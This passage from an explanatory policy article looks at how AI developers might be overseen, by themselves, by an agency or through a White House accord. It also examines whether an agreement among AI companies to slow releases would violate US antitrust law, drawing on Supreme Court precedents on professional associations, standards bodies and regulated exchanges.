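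Under self-policing, the developer decides until an official overrules it. An agency with published standards would be a heavier burden in ordinary times but more predictable in a crisis, if Congress also limited the use of export controls. Cato, which is generally suspicious of regulation, also objects to the wide discretion the accord leaves to the executive.

### What competition law allows

Any arrangement among developers must comply with the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared method for testing models is fairly safe because it helps customers compare products. An agreement to delay releases or slow research is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

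A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional association's rule that prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and doesn't let competitors decide otherwise among themselves. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

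Companies can break competition law when they set standards together. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that the makers were not immune from a competition claim. A safety test that happened to exclude open models might lead to a similar lawsuit. A 2004 law gives some protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

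Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" before companies could discuss pacing. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings might serve as one, which could make it the most important line in the text. That seems optimistic, because a Justice Department decision not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing. Some already have, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

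Federal oversight could solve the competition-law problem as well as the lack of enforcement. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that fixed commissions at the New York Stock Exchange were exempt from competition law because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A FINRA for AI might get the same protection if Congress created it by statute. The SAFE draft's approach is simpler, because a developer that slows down on a regulator's orders hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. A private authority has neither protection, so the more firmly it restrained its members, the more likely they would be to get sued.
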